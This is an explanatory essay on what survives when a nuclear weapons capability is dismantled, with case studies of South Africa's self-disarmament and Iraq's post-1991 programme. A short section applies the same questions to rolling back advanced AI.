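# What survives when a technology is dismantled: retained know-how, nuclear latency and whether AI can be rolled back

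## What dismantling removes and what it leaves

Rollback means giving up or removing an existing capability, as opposed to never building it. Most experience with it comes from nuclear weapons. South Africa took apart its own arsenal, and international inspectors dismantled Iraq's weapons programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, commits its members to work towards nuclear disarmament. More recently, researchers and campaigners have proposed halting or reversing advanced artificial intelligence. In both fields, a capability has very different kinds of parts, and some can survive dismantling.

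Gas centrifuges are cylinders that spin fast enough to separate the isotopes of uranium. If an air raid destroys a centrifuge hall at night, when it is empty, the state loses its machines but the engineers who built them survive. Their practical knowledge is harder to see than the machines, but an episode from the early years of Iran's programme illustrates it. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iran's engineers had the materials and plenty of written information, yet a significant number of their centrifuges lost balance and disintegrated. The engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that could unbalance a rotor turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute, and they solved the problem with fabric gloves.

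Carrigan's source is a 2006 television interview with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, so this is the official account, and the loss of "probably weeks" of work is her own estimate. Still, a raid on the hall would not undo this kind of lesson, because whoever rebuilt it would wear gloves from the first day.

### The five components of a capability

It helps to separate five components, because destroying, counting and copying work differently for each.

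| Component | In a nuclear weapons programme | Can a state destroy it? | Can inspectors count it? | Can someone copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished products | Warheads | Yes | With difficulty: warheads are easy to hide | Only by building more |
| Special materials | Highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium | Uranium yes, plutonium less completely | Yes, where they have access | Only by producing more |
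| Production equipment | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, warhead workshops | Yes | Yes, where they know the site | Only by building more |
| Explicit knowledge | Designs, manuals, test data | Only by finding every copy | No | Easily |
| Tacit knowledge and the organisation that holds it | Practised teams | Not directly, though it fades | They can list people but hardly measure skill | Slowly, by working together |

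Dismantling a warhead means separating its high explosives from its nuclear parts. The metal core, called the pit, can come out whole, and a state that stored its pits could put them back into weapons fairly quickly. What happens to the nuclear material therefore matters more than what happens to the weapon. Plant operators can dilute highly enriched uranium with natural or depleted uranium, and it would then have to be enriched again before it could be used in a weapon. Diluting plutonium with other plutonium isotopes doesn't offer the same protection, because nearly every mixture could be used in a weapon. The US National Academy of Sciences therefore proposed the more modest aim of making the plutonium as hard to get at as the plutonium in spent reactor fuel, by burning it in reactors or mixing it into glass with radioactive waste. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy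 and Persbo, 2011) explains this proposal.

How quickly equipment can be restored depends on how it was dismantled. Operators can reverse a plant's conversion to civilian use, but they have to rebuild a razed plant from scratch. Deliberate damage, which the disarmament literature calls disablement, can be as final as razing if repair would cost more than a new plant. It can also be mild, as at North Korea's Yongbyon site, where the disablement work was meant to delay a restart by about a year.

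Carrigan and others use a distinction between two kinds of knowledge drawn by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store, copy and pass on in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has formulated, and perhaps nobody can, so it passes mainly between people who work together. The blueprints that Soviet spies stole from the United States during the Second World War contained explicit knowledge. Tacit knowledge can become explicit, as the need for gloves did in Iran once somebody had worked it out and it was written in a manual.

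Inspectors cannot prove that a state has kept no copy of a document. George Perkovich and James Acton, whom Cliff and colleagues quote, compare this problem to that of the weapon designs sold by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, since nobody can establish how far those designs have spread. Nor can a government remove what its scientists know without what Perkovich and Acton call "gross violations of human rights". It could monitor what former weapons scientists publish, but monitoring the process workers who know how to make the components would be harder and would soon conflict with their civil liberties.

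Unlike files, however, tacit knowledge disappears with the people who hold it. Even with computer-controlled tools, weapon components require highly skilled machinists, who learn the work on the job. Perkovich and Acton infer that a disarmed state's advantage might last about as long as its final generation of designers, engineers and process workers, after which it would find the bomb roughly as hard to build as any other state would. In a paper for a meeting on the subject, Wilton Park (2023), a British conference centre, expects the knowledge and expertise to last for many generations. The two views conflict less than they seem to if the documents last and the skills do not, but then the rebuilders would have to relearn part of the craft.

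Organisation matters too, because experts who have dispersed can do less than a working team. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a weapons complex as a system of materials, competencies, meanings (the beliefs that make the weapon seem necessary) and institutions. When the links between these elements break, the elements may vanish, lie dormant or become part of something else, as when a weapons physicist takes a job in a civil laboratory. Drawing on studies of abandoned technologies, Ritchie distinguishes weak decline, in which production stops but everything else stays in place, from strong decline, in which materials and skilled people are gone and only disconnected remnants survive. Recovery from strong decline is possible but very difficult.

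### Nuclear latency and the hard part of a weapon

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and this is the hardest part to get. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent. Weapon designers would need at least 20 per cent in practice, and usually use more than 90, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Because the isotopes are chemically almost identical, enrichment plants separate them by their slight difference in mass, using centrifuges that demand extreme precision. Plutonium is made from uranium in a reactor, and a reprocessing plant then extracts it chemically from the intensely radioactive fuel.

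Cliff and colleagues compare two disarmed states that both have missiles and know-how. One also has intact pits but no plant for assembling warheads, while the other has the assembly plant but no fissile material. The first will probably rearm more easily, since an assembly plant is easier to build and conceal than an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

Definitions of nuclear latency, the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them fairly quickly, tend to focus on fissile material. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, call a state latent if it has an operating enrichment or reprocessing capability and has not used it to acquire weapons. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, instead asks how quickly a given government could build a weapon if it chose to. A state that keeps this ability as a deliberate policy is hedging.

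Breakout time is the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon. *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary by Alvin Chew of RSIS, a Singapore research school, puts that amount at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, enriched to 90 per cent, and estimates breakout time from a state's declared stockpile and plant capacity. The estimate leaves out the work of turning the material into a device. Reconstitution time is the time from a decision to rebuild a dismantled capability until it works again, and it depends largely on the engineers. Breakout time assumes a functioning plant, so reconstitution time is the more useful figure for the state with the bombed centrifuge hall.

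### How many states could, and how many did

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012, only ten of which went on to acquire arsenals. The underlying records, published in *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann, 2016), cover 253 enrichment and reprocessing plants, with their periods of operation and whether they had a military purpose or foreign help. Whitlark and Mehta count 32 latent states and the same ten with weapons, while *Atomic Ambiguity*, a later article on latency and cooperation, counts 31 latent states and thirteen that have at some time been armed. The higher figure probably includes the three former Soviet republics that inherited warheads without having built them.

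Counting plants improved on previous methods. Sagan shows that earlier datasets used proxies such as car and radio factories for expertise in explosives and electronics. One dataset rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one five years later. Sagan also traces how a remark by Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, was repeated without its condition. In 2004 ElBaradei cited estimates that 40 or more countries had the know-how to make weapons if they had the fissile material. Within a year Greenpeace was claiming he had said that 35 to 40 countries could make them in several months.

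A plant count does not measure weaponisation skill, the ability to turn metal and explosives into a working device. A state without that skill could own every physical part of a warhead and be unable to assemble one. A plant count also does not show intent. Of Whitlark and Mehta's 32 states, 27 had pursued weapons at some point, ten of them successfully, and the other five never had anything beyond an energy programme. A foreign government looking at a new enrichment plant can rarely be sure whether its owner will pursue weapons, and the owner may change its mind.

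If latency means having a plant in operation, the state in the opening example stops being latent on the night of the raid. By Sagan's question it may still be quite latent, because its engineers could start again. This gap matters most for rollback. A dataset of plants records the loss of the plant but not the engineers' ability to start again.

### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

At the 2000 NPT review conference, member states adopted a principle of irreversibility for nuclear disarmament. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, 2025) notes the common view that complete technical irreversibility is impossible because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build the weapons. The main challenge to that view is MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that states could in a sense uninvent nuclear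 weapons by letting the tacit skill needed to build them die out.

Cliff and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with the question of how expensive and how hard it would be to rearm. They arrange the answers on a five-level scale, with each level adding to the one before.

| Level | What the state newly gives up | What it still has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assembled warheads; production of fissile material for weapons | Pits, other stocks, all its plants |
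| 2 | The pits | Other fissile stocks, all its plants |
| 3 | All highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium; freedom from inspection | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, under monitoring |
| 4 | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Reactors and other civil facilities |
| 5 | Every nuclear facility, reactors included | People and documents |

The scale is based on fissile material because that is the largest obstacle to rearmament. It leaves out warhead workshops and missiles, though closing the workshops would add delay at any level. No level covers the engineers or their papers, which Cliff and colleagues discuss separately. Inspection can detect rearmament and perhaps deter it, but cannot physically prevent it.

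A 2018 working paper of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of states that studies how to check disarmament, distinguished "adequate" from "total" irreversibility. In Ritchie's account, total irreversibility is a permanent and absolute guarantee against rearmament, which no process can deliver because a state determined to rearm regardless of time and cost will probably succeed. Adequate irreversibility means making disarmament as hard to reverse as the purpose requires. Ritchie adds that a state's intent matters as well as its capacity, and that stigma could make a return to nuclear weapons politically very hard even for a state that had the means.

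Some strategists would let disarmed states keep the ability to rebuild their weapons. Jonathan Schell argued that if they all could, none would gain much by cheating, because the others would soon follow. The National Academy of Sciences saw some merit in this, but warned that permitted weapons work would give cover to forbidden work and that states might race to rearm in a crisis. A lot depends on how long rebuilding takes and whether every state knows this.

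### The same questions for AI

The finished product in AI is a file of weights, the numbers that determine what a model does with a given input. Training sets these numbers through a long computation on many specialised chips. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing for a single user than training did. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model without knowing how to train one. Unlike a warhead, the file can be copied as easily as a document.

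That difference makes it unsafe to carry conclusions straight over from uranium to software, but one can put the same four questions to any attempt at rollback:

1. What did the dismantling remove, or what would it remove?
2. What stayed, and in whose hands?
3. How long does rebuilding take?
4. Does that time lengthen or shorten as the years pass?

People tend to overlook whether the reconstitution time is getting longer or shorter. It lengthens as experts retire and skills go unpracticed, but a growing civil nuclear industry shortens it by keeping fuel-cycle plants running and training people to operate them.

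## South Africa: an arsenal taken apart by its owner

South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It did so in secret, using the people who had built them, and told the world two years later. No foreign power forced the decision or watched the work. The case is a good test of how far a willing state can go in dismantling an arsenal, although much of the evidence comes from the people who did the work.

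### Building and dismantling the arsenal

The programme started in 1971 at the Atomic Energy Board, the state's nuclear research body, as a study of explosives for mining and construction. Soviet and American satellites spotted its test site in August 1977, and the Board dropped the planned test. A year later the government adopted a strategy of nuclear deterrence. In 1980 it moved the work to Armscor, the state arms corporation, whose new weapons plant west of Pretoria was called Kentron Circle. This outline comes from the University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007), a study of what became of the staff.

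The programme employed about 70 people in the early 1980s and about 230 when it ended in 1989, roughly half of whom worked directly on weapons. About 400 people worked on it in total, not counting the staff of the separate corporation that enriched the uranium. At its peak it could make one or two weapons a year, and it produced seven devices, or six by some early accounts. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimates that the programme's total cost was a tiny fraction of South Africa's defence budget.

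F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and halted the programme at once, as he was starting negotiations on a new democratic order. Dismantling took until 1991. The staff took the devices apart, recast the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, as the Board was by then called. They also dismantled the equipment for making weapons. Most of the staff stayed on for this work, so the team that knew how to build the devices was still largely together when the last one was taken apart.

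A brief from the time of the later inspections, put online as Nonproarchive's *South Africa* (2023), reports South Africa's claim that it had also destroyed the drawings and computer software. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer on the inspection team, confirms that most records were gone before the inspectors could see them. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), he concludes that a disarming state should not destroy evidence before anyone has analysed it. Destroying the documents made rebuilding harder, but it also removed the best way to check what South Africa had built.

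The weapons plant, renamed Advena, was meant to switch to civilian and conventional arms research. Denel, a new state arms company, took it over in 1992, but the conversion failed and the plant closed the following year. Its presses and machine tools went to other industries, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored them until 2004.

### Checking the story afterwards

South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and on 16 September signed a safeguards agreement, which opened all its nuclear material to inspection. The first inspection team arrived that November, according to *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), an account by three IAEA officials.

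South Africa's first inventory listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium that it had never declared. The inventory contained no reference to a weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. The government did not have to explain where the uranium had come from, but foreign observers correctly guessed that there had been a weapons programme, and De Klerk confirmed this on 24 March 1993. The IAEA then added weapons specialists to its team and, according to von Baeckmann and colleagues, widened the team's task to cover the former programme.

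Kelley was the only member of the IAEA's staff with the clearance and background to examine the weapons claims in full. That investigation took about 30 person-days in the field, while checking the uranium accounts took hundreds. According to VERTIC (2021), a British organisation that studies verification, South Africa remains the only practical attempt to verify how much fissile material an enrichment programme produced outside inspection. The IAEA had finished checking the initial declaration by 1995, but it didn't formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. Inspectors were still working out the contents of some waste in 2012.

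The history of the weapons was harder to check than the uranium, which leaves residues that inspectors can measure. Kelley writes that South Africa's declarations about its weapons work proved true "as far as could be determined", and that the government granted every request to visit other sites. But the participants disagree even about when the weapons programme began. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* reports that de Klerk dated it to 1974, which IAEA officials accepted, while Waldo Stumpf, a former head of the Atomic Energy Corporation, held that the official purpose remained peaceful until 1977.

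By agreement, the inspectors could not ask about the military delivery systems or the foreign sources of equipment, materials and expertise. South Africa had been under sanctions, and the answers might have exposed people and companies still in the country to prosecution. Kelley considers both limits reasonable and says they did not impede the inquiry. That seems right for the weapons, but the second limit left the suppliers unexamined, and some of them reappeared ten years later.

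In the late 1990s, the IAEA lost its files on its inspectors' day-to-day work in South Africa. When some of them resurfaced in 2008, somebody shredded them. All the inspectors who went there have retired and many have died, so the practical knowledge of how to verify a dismantled arsenal has faded too.

### The uranium that stayed

South Africa kept the uranium from its weapons. Kelley puts the stock at "hundreds of kilograms" of weapon-usable metal, which the country has used under inspection to make medical isotopes. South Africa therefore reaches only level 2 on the five-level scale of Cliff and colleagues.

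This is legal, because any state that complies with its safeguards agreement may hold weapon-grade uranium. How much other governments will tolerate depends on how far they trust the owner. When Libya gave up a failing weapons programme in 2003, the United States took away even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. South Africa had invited the inspectors in and was allowed to keep material far closer to being usable in a bomb.

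The United States has nevertheless pressed South Africa to part with the uranium, without success. *Staying the Course* (Pretorius, 2024) reports that South African policymakers consider disarmament irreversible once a state has taken its fissile material out of military use and put it under international safeguards. South Africa has already done both. Pretorius argues that it would need to see similar efforts from the nuclear-armed states before it gave up the uranium and the right to enrich more. An older grievance may also play a part, since the United States once went back on its arrangements to supply fuel for Safari-1, South Africa's research reactor.

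South Africa also kept its civil nuclear industry. Safari-1 and its laboratories are at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, and two power reactors run at Koeberg, near Cape Town. Inspectors never found any weapons activity at these sites, but the sites give the country a continuing supply of people trained to work with reactors and radioactive material.

### Where the staff went

For the University of Pretoria study, researchers sent questionnaires in 2004 to every former employee of the weapons programme they could trace, and analysed 118 replies. On average, respondents had joined at just under 30, stayed seven and a half years and left at 37. Just over half were graduates. Only about a quarter said they had acquired unique or specialised skills that the end of the programme made obsolete.

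On leaving, 35 per cent went straight to another firm, 32 per cent transferred within the state nuclear or arms groups, and 26 per cent became unemployed for a time. The rest retired or started businesses. A quarter of respondents found work directly related to their old jobs. Half the unemployed were out of work for more than about six months, and 13 per cent were still unemployed after four years. Redundancy pay was at first only one week's pay for each year of service, and two weeks' from 1992.

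In March 1994 sixteen former employees publicly threatened to sell information about the programme to the highest bidder unless they received better packages, worth over a million US dollars in total. Armscor took legal action to silence them, and they dropped the threat. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *South Africa* (1994), a telegram dated 15 April, refers to "disgruntled" scientists demanding severance pay in return for their silence. Some of the group later told the university's researcher in private that they had been bluffing to get a better deal. They had reason to say this even if it was untrue, but there is no sign that any of them sold anything.

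The study rates the risk that former staff would help another state's weapons programme as moderate to high, mainly because of financial hardship and unclear secrecy rules. Its evidence for hardship is solid, since 44 per cent of respondents earned less after leaving. Its finding that 71 per cent of those laid off were "very dissatisfied" is weaker. The researcher didn't ask them directly how satisfied they were, but calculated a score by multiplying seven factors, including lost income and time out of work, so people who had been laid off were bound to score badly.

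Few foreign buyers seem to have approached the respondents. Four reported offers of nuclear or arms work abroad, and one person who had been approached had not reported it at the time. At least 11 per cent had worked overseas. The true share is probably higher, since the researcher had an overseas address for only one person, and anyone who had sold secrets was unlikely to fill in the form. One man said, "I talk freely but nobody is very interested", but most believed that everything remained classified.

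### The contractors and the Khan network

To the researcher's knowledge, none of the roughly 400 weapons staff helped another country towards a bomb. But a South African contractor, Johan Meyer, later became involved with A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which was helping Libya to acquire centrifuges. Meyer had worked for the Uranium Enrichment Corporation until 1980, when he resigned and set up his own business supplying process piping for its enrichment plants.

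Two of his associates, Gerhard Wisser, a German, and Daniel Geiges, a Swiss, were permanent residents of South Africa. The police arrested them in 2004, and prosecutors charged them with trying to procure centrifuge equipment for Libya. Both had long-standing ties to Krisch Engineering, which, according to a state witness, had imported equipment for South Africa's own nuclear programme in the 1980s.

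The University of Pretoria survey covered only the people who worked on the explosives, which left out the enrichment corporation and its contractors. Libya was trying to buy the means of making fissile material, so people who could build and import equipment for an enrichment plant had more to offer it than most of the bomb team. These contractors also had ordinary engineering businesses, with customers and workshops that survived the end of the programme. In 1993 the inspectors agreed not to ask about suppliers like the firms that had helped South Africa get round sanctions.

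This is hard to count as a failure of dismantling, because the government never set out to dismantle its suppliers. But it means that the capability extended beyond the weapons plant and its employees. A state might close every site on an inspector's list and still have firms able to sell part of the knowledge abroad.

### What rebuilding would take

Steven Flank's 1993 account of the programme helps explain why its parts had different fates. Flank treats a nuclear weapons programme as a network of people, institutions, materials and political support that somebody has to assemble and hold together. Ritchie uses Flank's work on South Africa as evidence that a state can dismantle such a network. De Klerk first withdrew political support, and then the state dismantled the weapons plant and disbanded its team. The uranium passed into the civil nuclear network, and the suppliers found new customers.

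South Africa would not have to enrich any uranium to rearm. Its hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched metal would probably be enough for several weapons at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each, depending on how highly enriched the metal is and how much isotope production has used up. Its breakout time is therefore close to zero.

Reconstitution time is much longer. South Africa would need a new weapons workshop, new designs and people able to carry them out. The original programme took about eight years, from 1971 to 1979, to complete its first device, and another three to make one that an aircraft could drop. A second attempt should be quicker, since the uranium exists and engineers know that a simple design can work. Kelley expects that nobody would want to re-create such primitive bombs, which is one reason the IAEA could stop monitoring the old equipment. A government that wanted a modern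 missile warhead would have to build something its predecessors had only studied.

It would also find few of the original staff still working. Somebody who left at the average age of 37 when the plant closed in 1993 would be about 70 in 2026. If the survey is representative, only about a hundred people ever had skills specific to the weapons programme, and most of them must now be past retirement age. South Africa is therefore approaching the point at which Perkovich and Acton would expect its advantage to run out. General skills in machining, electronics and reactor physics are easier to replace, because other industries still need them.

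The political obstacles have grown too. South Africa joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports, in 1995, and it now belongs to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa* judged it compliant with that treaty's prohibitions on developing and possessing the weapons in 2023. A later government could abandon these commitments, but it would have to take the uranium from a stock that inspectors check. Other states would then probably have some warning before the first device was ready, and the more a new team had to relearn, the longer that warning would be.

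## Iraq after 1991: a weapons programme that decayed

South Africa's government dismantled its weapons by choice and kept the uranium. Iraq never completed a weapon, and foreign inspectors dismantled its programme after it lost the Gulf War of 1991, while the Iraqi government was still hiding parts of the programme from them. Several thousand trained people remained. In 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

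The fullest account comes from the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion. *Nuclear*, a chapter of the report that the group's head, Charles Duelfer, delivered in 2004, is based on interviews with Iraqi scientists and officials, captured documents and site visits.

### How near Iraq came to a weapon

In the 1970s Iraq bought a reactor from France that could have given it a route to plutonium. Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981. Iraq never replaced it and turned instead to uranium enrichment, which it could do in secret.

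Iraqi scientists looked at nearly every way of enriching uranium. Iraq invested most in electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), in which magnets bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter and heavier isotopes land in different places. It began building a large EMIS plant at Tarmiya in 1987. A separate organisation worked on centrifuges and made slow progress until August 1988, when German engineers arrived in Baghdad with European design data, which the Iraqis immediately copied. A third group designed the weapon and was building a site for it at Al Athir.

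When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its government ordered a crash programme to make one bomb. It planned to take IAEA-inspected fuel from Iraq's research reactors and enrich some of it further in a cascade of 50 linked centrifuges, but the engineers had only one centrifuge running, on a test stand. The weapon designers had finished one set of the electronics that fire the explosives, but their castings of uranium metal were full of voids and impurities.

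In findings reprinted in the British journal Disarmament Diplomacy, the IAEA credited Iraq with major progress on the weapon but said it still had significant hurdles to overcome. Iraq was much further behind on fissile material. Its own plants had produced at most a few grams of weapon-usable material (IAEA 1998), a tiny fraction of what one weapon needs.

### What the inspectors removed

Bombing during the war wrecked most of the important sites, including Tarmiya. It missed the centrifuge research centre at Rashdiya and the planned centrifuge plant at Al Furat because Iraq's enemies did not know about them. In April 1991 Iraq gave the inspectors a declaration that left out most of the programme. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, ordered his staff to gather everything that would reveal a breach of the NPT. He also ordered that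 a senior scientist keep at least one full set of the nuclear documents.

The army hid equipment, and laboratories moved into universities. Some boxes from Al Athir had already gone to a secondary school and a primary school. In the summer of 1991 the inspectors seized parts of the machines used for electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), a method of enriching uranium. The Iraqis then dug up large quantities of EMIS equipment and handed it over for destruction. In September the inspectors found the documents that exposed the weapon project. Iraqi officials took most of them back by force and kept them for about six hours, long enough to remove some, according to IAEA extracts published by the Federation of American Scientists.

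The IAEA destroyed Al Athir between April and June 1992. The reactor fuel, Iraq's only sizeable stock of highly enriched uranium, left the country in 1991 and 1994, according to the Iraqi government's account, *Iraq's fulfillment of UNSCR 687 (1991)* (1997). Its removal closed the route the crash programme had relied on.

After Kamel defected in August 1995, the government invited an IAEA delegation to Baghdad to receive information that it said he had told officials to withhold. The inspectors learned of the crash programme this way. By 1998 they had found no sign that Iraq could still physically produce a useful amount of fissile material. An IAEA article cautioned that "no indications" of a remaining capability gave only limited assurance. One known gap was that Iraq never handed over a full set of the German engineers' centrifuge documents.

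### The centrifuge in the garden

Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge programme, buried its blueprints and some key components in a barrel in his garden in 1991. IAEA inspectors interviewed him several times, most recently in 2002, and he told them nothing about the barrel. He handed everything over to American officials after the 2003 invasion. The CIA (2003) reported his claim that the collection was a complete template for rebuilding the enrichment programme.

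David Kay, a former weapons inspector then advising the CIA, said that no normal inspection could have found the barrel. "I couldn't have done it," he told CNN (The Washington Times, 2003). This is the problem of hidden copies that Perkovich and Acton described, and here the copy included sample parts.

Iraqis disagreed about who had wanted the barrel kept. Obeidi said that Kamel approved the hiding place in 1991 and that Qusay Hussein, one of Saddam's sons, confirmed the order in 1992. Amir al-Sadi, Saddam's former scientific adviser, told the survey group that any scientist who kept such material at home was acting on his own. Both men had reasons to slant their accounts, since Obeidi was seeking American protection and al-Sadi had served the government to the end. Kamel's order about keeping documents makes Obeidi's account of 1991 plausible. But Obeidi himself said that nobody contacted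 him about the barrel after 1992, and the survey group could not show that the government still knew about it.

A second scientist had hidden EMIS reports, foreign patents, high-purity graphite and a mass spectrometer near his home. The government had not specifically told him to hide them, though he believed his supervisors knew.

The blueprints would have saved Obeidi's successors a lot of design work, and the early research might have needed only one centrifuge. After that, the survey group estimated, Iraq would have had to:

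- redevelop and test the methods for manufacturing centrifuges;
- build thousands of them;
- learn to run them as a plant;
- produce tonnes of uranium hexafluoride to feed them.

The barrel could not supply any of this, and the war and the inspectors had removed most of the equipment for it.

### How the ability decayed

The survey group concluded that Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it "progressively decayed after that date". Saddam had wanted to preserve that ability. Several senior Iraqis told the group they assumed he would restart the programme once the United Nations lifted its sanctions.

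The weapons organisation, known as Petrochemical Project 3, officially dissolved in March 1992. Kamel spread its staff around state companies, often moving whole groups together. One scientist said the aim was to keep teams ready for a new programme, but the survey group found no clear proof of this. Iraq also needed engineers to rebuild after the war. Some of the new work used the old skills. At the Ibn Sina company, chemists purified phosphoric acid and separated rare-earth metals by processes similar to those for extracting uranium.

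The companies merged, split and changed their names throughout the 1990s. The most experienced people also tended to go into management. Of the 20 former members of the programme whose later jobs the survey group lists, at least nine were directors general of state companies or research centres by the late 1990s. Someone who runs a factory may remember how an enrichment plant works, but is unlikely to stay in practice at building one.

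The rail gun, an electromagnetic launcher intended for air defence, gives some idea of what the remaining experts could do. Khalid Sa'id, who had led the design of the nuclear weapon, ran one such project from 1999 with several of his old colleagues. His papers specified experiments at up to 10,000 metres per second, a speed useful for weapons research. The team's best shot launched a 28-gram piece of plastic at 885 metres per second. The team also designed new generators for the gun but reportedly could not complete them because it lacked precision machinery. Al-Sadi thought the project was worthless.

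Al-Sadi also told the survey group that Iraqi science had declined under sanctions. He said that younger scientists could not tell the difference between validating an idea and being able to mass-produce something. If he was right, the older generation had failed to pass on much of its practical knowledge.

The equipment was also wearing out, and by 2001 some machines in the workshop at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, no longer worked properly. Foreign dealers were reluctant to sell to the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, so it bought new machine tools through the military industries. Two commission employees chose mostly Asian models, which former staff described as cheap and prone to break.

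In 1997 a new head of the military industries abolished the extra pay of the former nuclear staff, and by 1999 many scientists were leaving the Atomic Energy Commission because conditions were so poor. To keep the specialists, Saddam raised salaries, forbade scientists to leave their posts and began to call the former weapons staff "my people". The military industries also increased their research projects at universities from about 40 in 1997 to about 3,200 in 2002, partly to train a new generation, but the original teams had dispersed years earlier.

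Many of the survey group's witnesses were former officials with good reason to deny that a programme existed. The group's conclusion also rests on searches, which found no plant for converting or enriching uranium and no means of casting highly enriched metal, though looting after the invasion left gaps in the physical evidence. A more serious limitation for the question of rollback is that the group did not estimate how long rebuilding would have taken in 1991 and in 2002. It established that rebuilding would have taken longer as the years passed, but not how much longer. The programme's decline may have slowed after 1996, when the United Nations began to let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and some of the money reached the laboratories.

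Iraq's engineers still knew that a weapon was possible and roughly how to build one, but their ability to do it faded. Iraq is therefore a useful check on the common view, restated by Ford (2024) in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, that surviving know-how rules out irreversible disarmament. A state that has lost this ability can still start again, since a lack of tacit knowledge tends to slow a weapons programme rather than stop it, as Dennis argues in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*.

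### Why the estimate of 2002 was wrong

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could build a weapon by the end of the decade. Most agencies cited Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, magnets and machine tools, and signs that it was reassembling its nuclear specialists. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. It did not think the evidence made a compelling case, and it declined to predict when Iraq would complete activities it did not see taking place.

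Much of the evidence was real. Iraq did buy the machine tools, and Saddam did order the Atomic Energy Commission to keep its nuclear scientists together. In the last year before the war, Iraq also planned a magnet production line and bought equipment for winding carbon fibre, both of which could have helped a centrifuge programme. The survey group found that each project had a specific military or commercial purpose, such as making missile parts. The tubes were most likely for artillery rockets.

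The analysts had treated people and equipment that could have served a weapons programme as evidence that one was running. An industrial country under sanctions, with a large army and several thousand former nuclear staff, will have such people and equipment whether or not it has a programme. Stronger evidence would have been work with few other uses, such as producing uranium hexafluoride in quantity or casting highly enriched metal. The Iraq Survey Group found no such work. It found a letter from May 2001 in which Iraq's embassy in Nairobi reported that it had turned down a Ugandan businessman's offer of uranium.

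Even people inside the government could easily make this mistake. In 2001 Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister in charge of the military industries, suspected that the new machine tools were for a revived weapons programme. He knew that Sa'id was involved, that the project was secret and that centrifuges need precise machining, but admitted he had no concrete evidence. Iraq had, in fact, reported the machines to the United Nations.

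Duelfer said that foreign analysts had very little contact with Iraq and few sources there, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004). They also knew that inspectors had missed a huge programme before 1991, which probably made them less willing to be reassured by a lack of evidence.

Obeidi's barrel then led to the same disagreement. Fox News' *White House, U.N. Nuke Agency Differ on Iraq Centrifuge Find* reported that the White House presented the find as support for its claim that Iraq had concealed weapons programmes, while the IAEA took it as proof that nobody had revived the nuclear programme. Iraq had certainly concealed the barrel, but a government rebuilding its centrifuges would have had reason to dig it up.

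### Finding work for weapons scientists

Saddam kept his specialists employed so that he could use them again. Other governments have paid weapons scientists to do civilian work to keep others from hiring them. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of its weapons specialists faced poverty, and American officials feared that some would sell their skills abroad. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1992, offered them paid civilian research. Agahi explains in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (2026) that the aim was to remove the financial pressure on scientists to sell what they knew, not to make them forget it.

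It is hard to say how well this worked, because nobody can count the sales that would otherwise have taken place. Even identifying the right people to pay is difficult. The science centre classified participants by their weapons expertise, and the US Department of Energy checked the backgrounds of applicants to its own scheme in several stages. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined that process. The department's work with nuclear scientists also had no clearly defined end point, which made success harder to judge.

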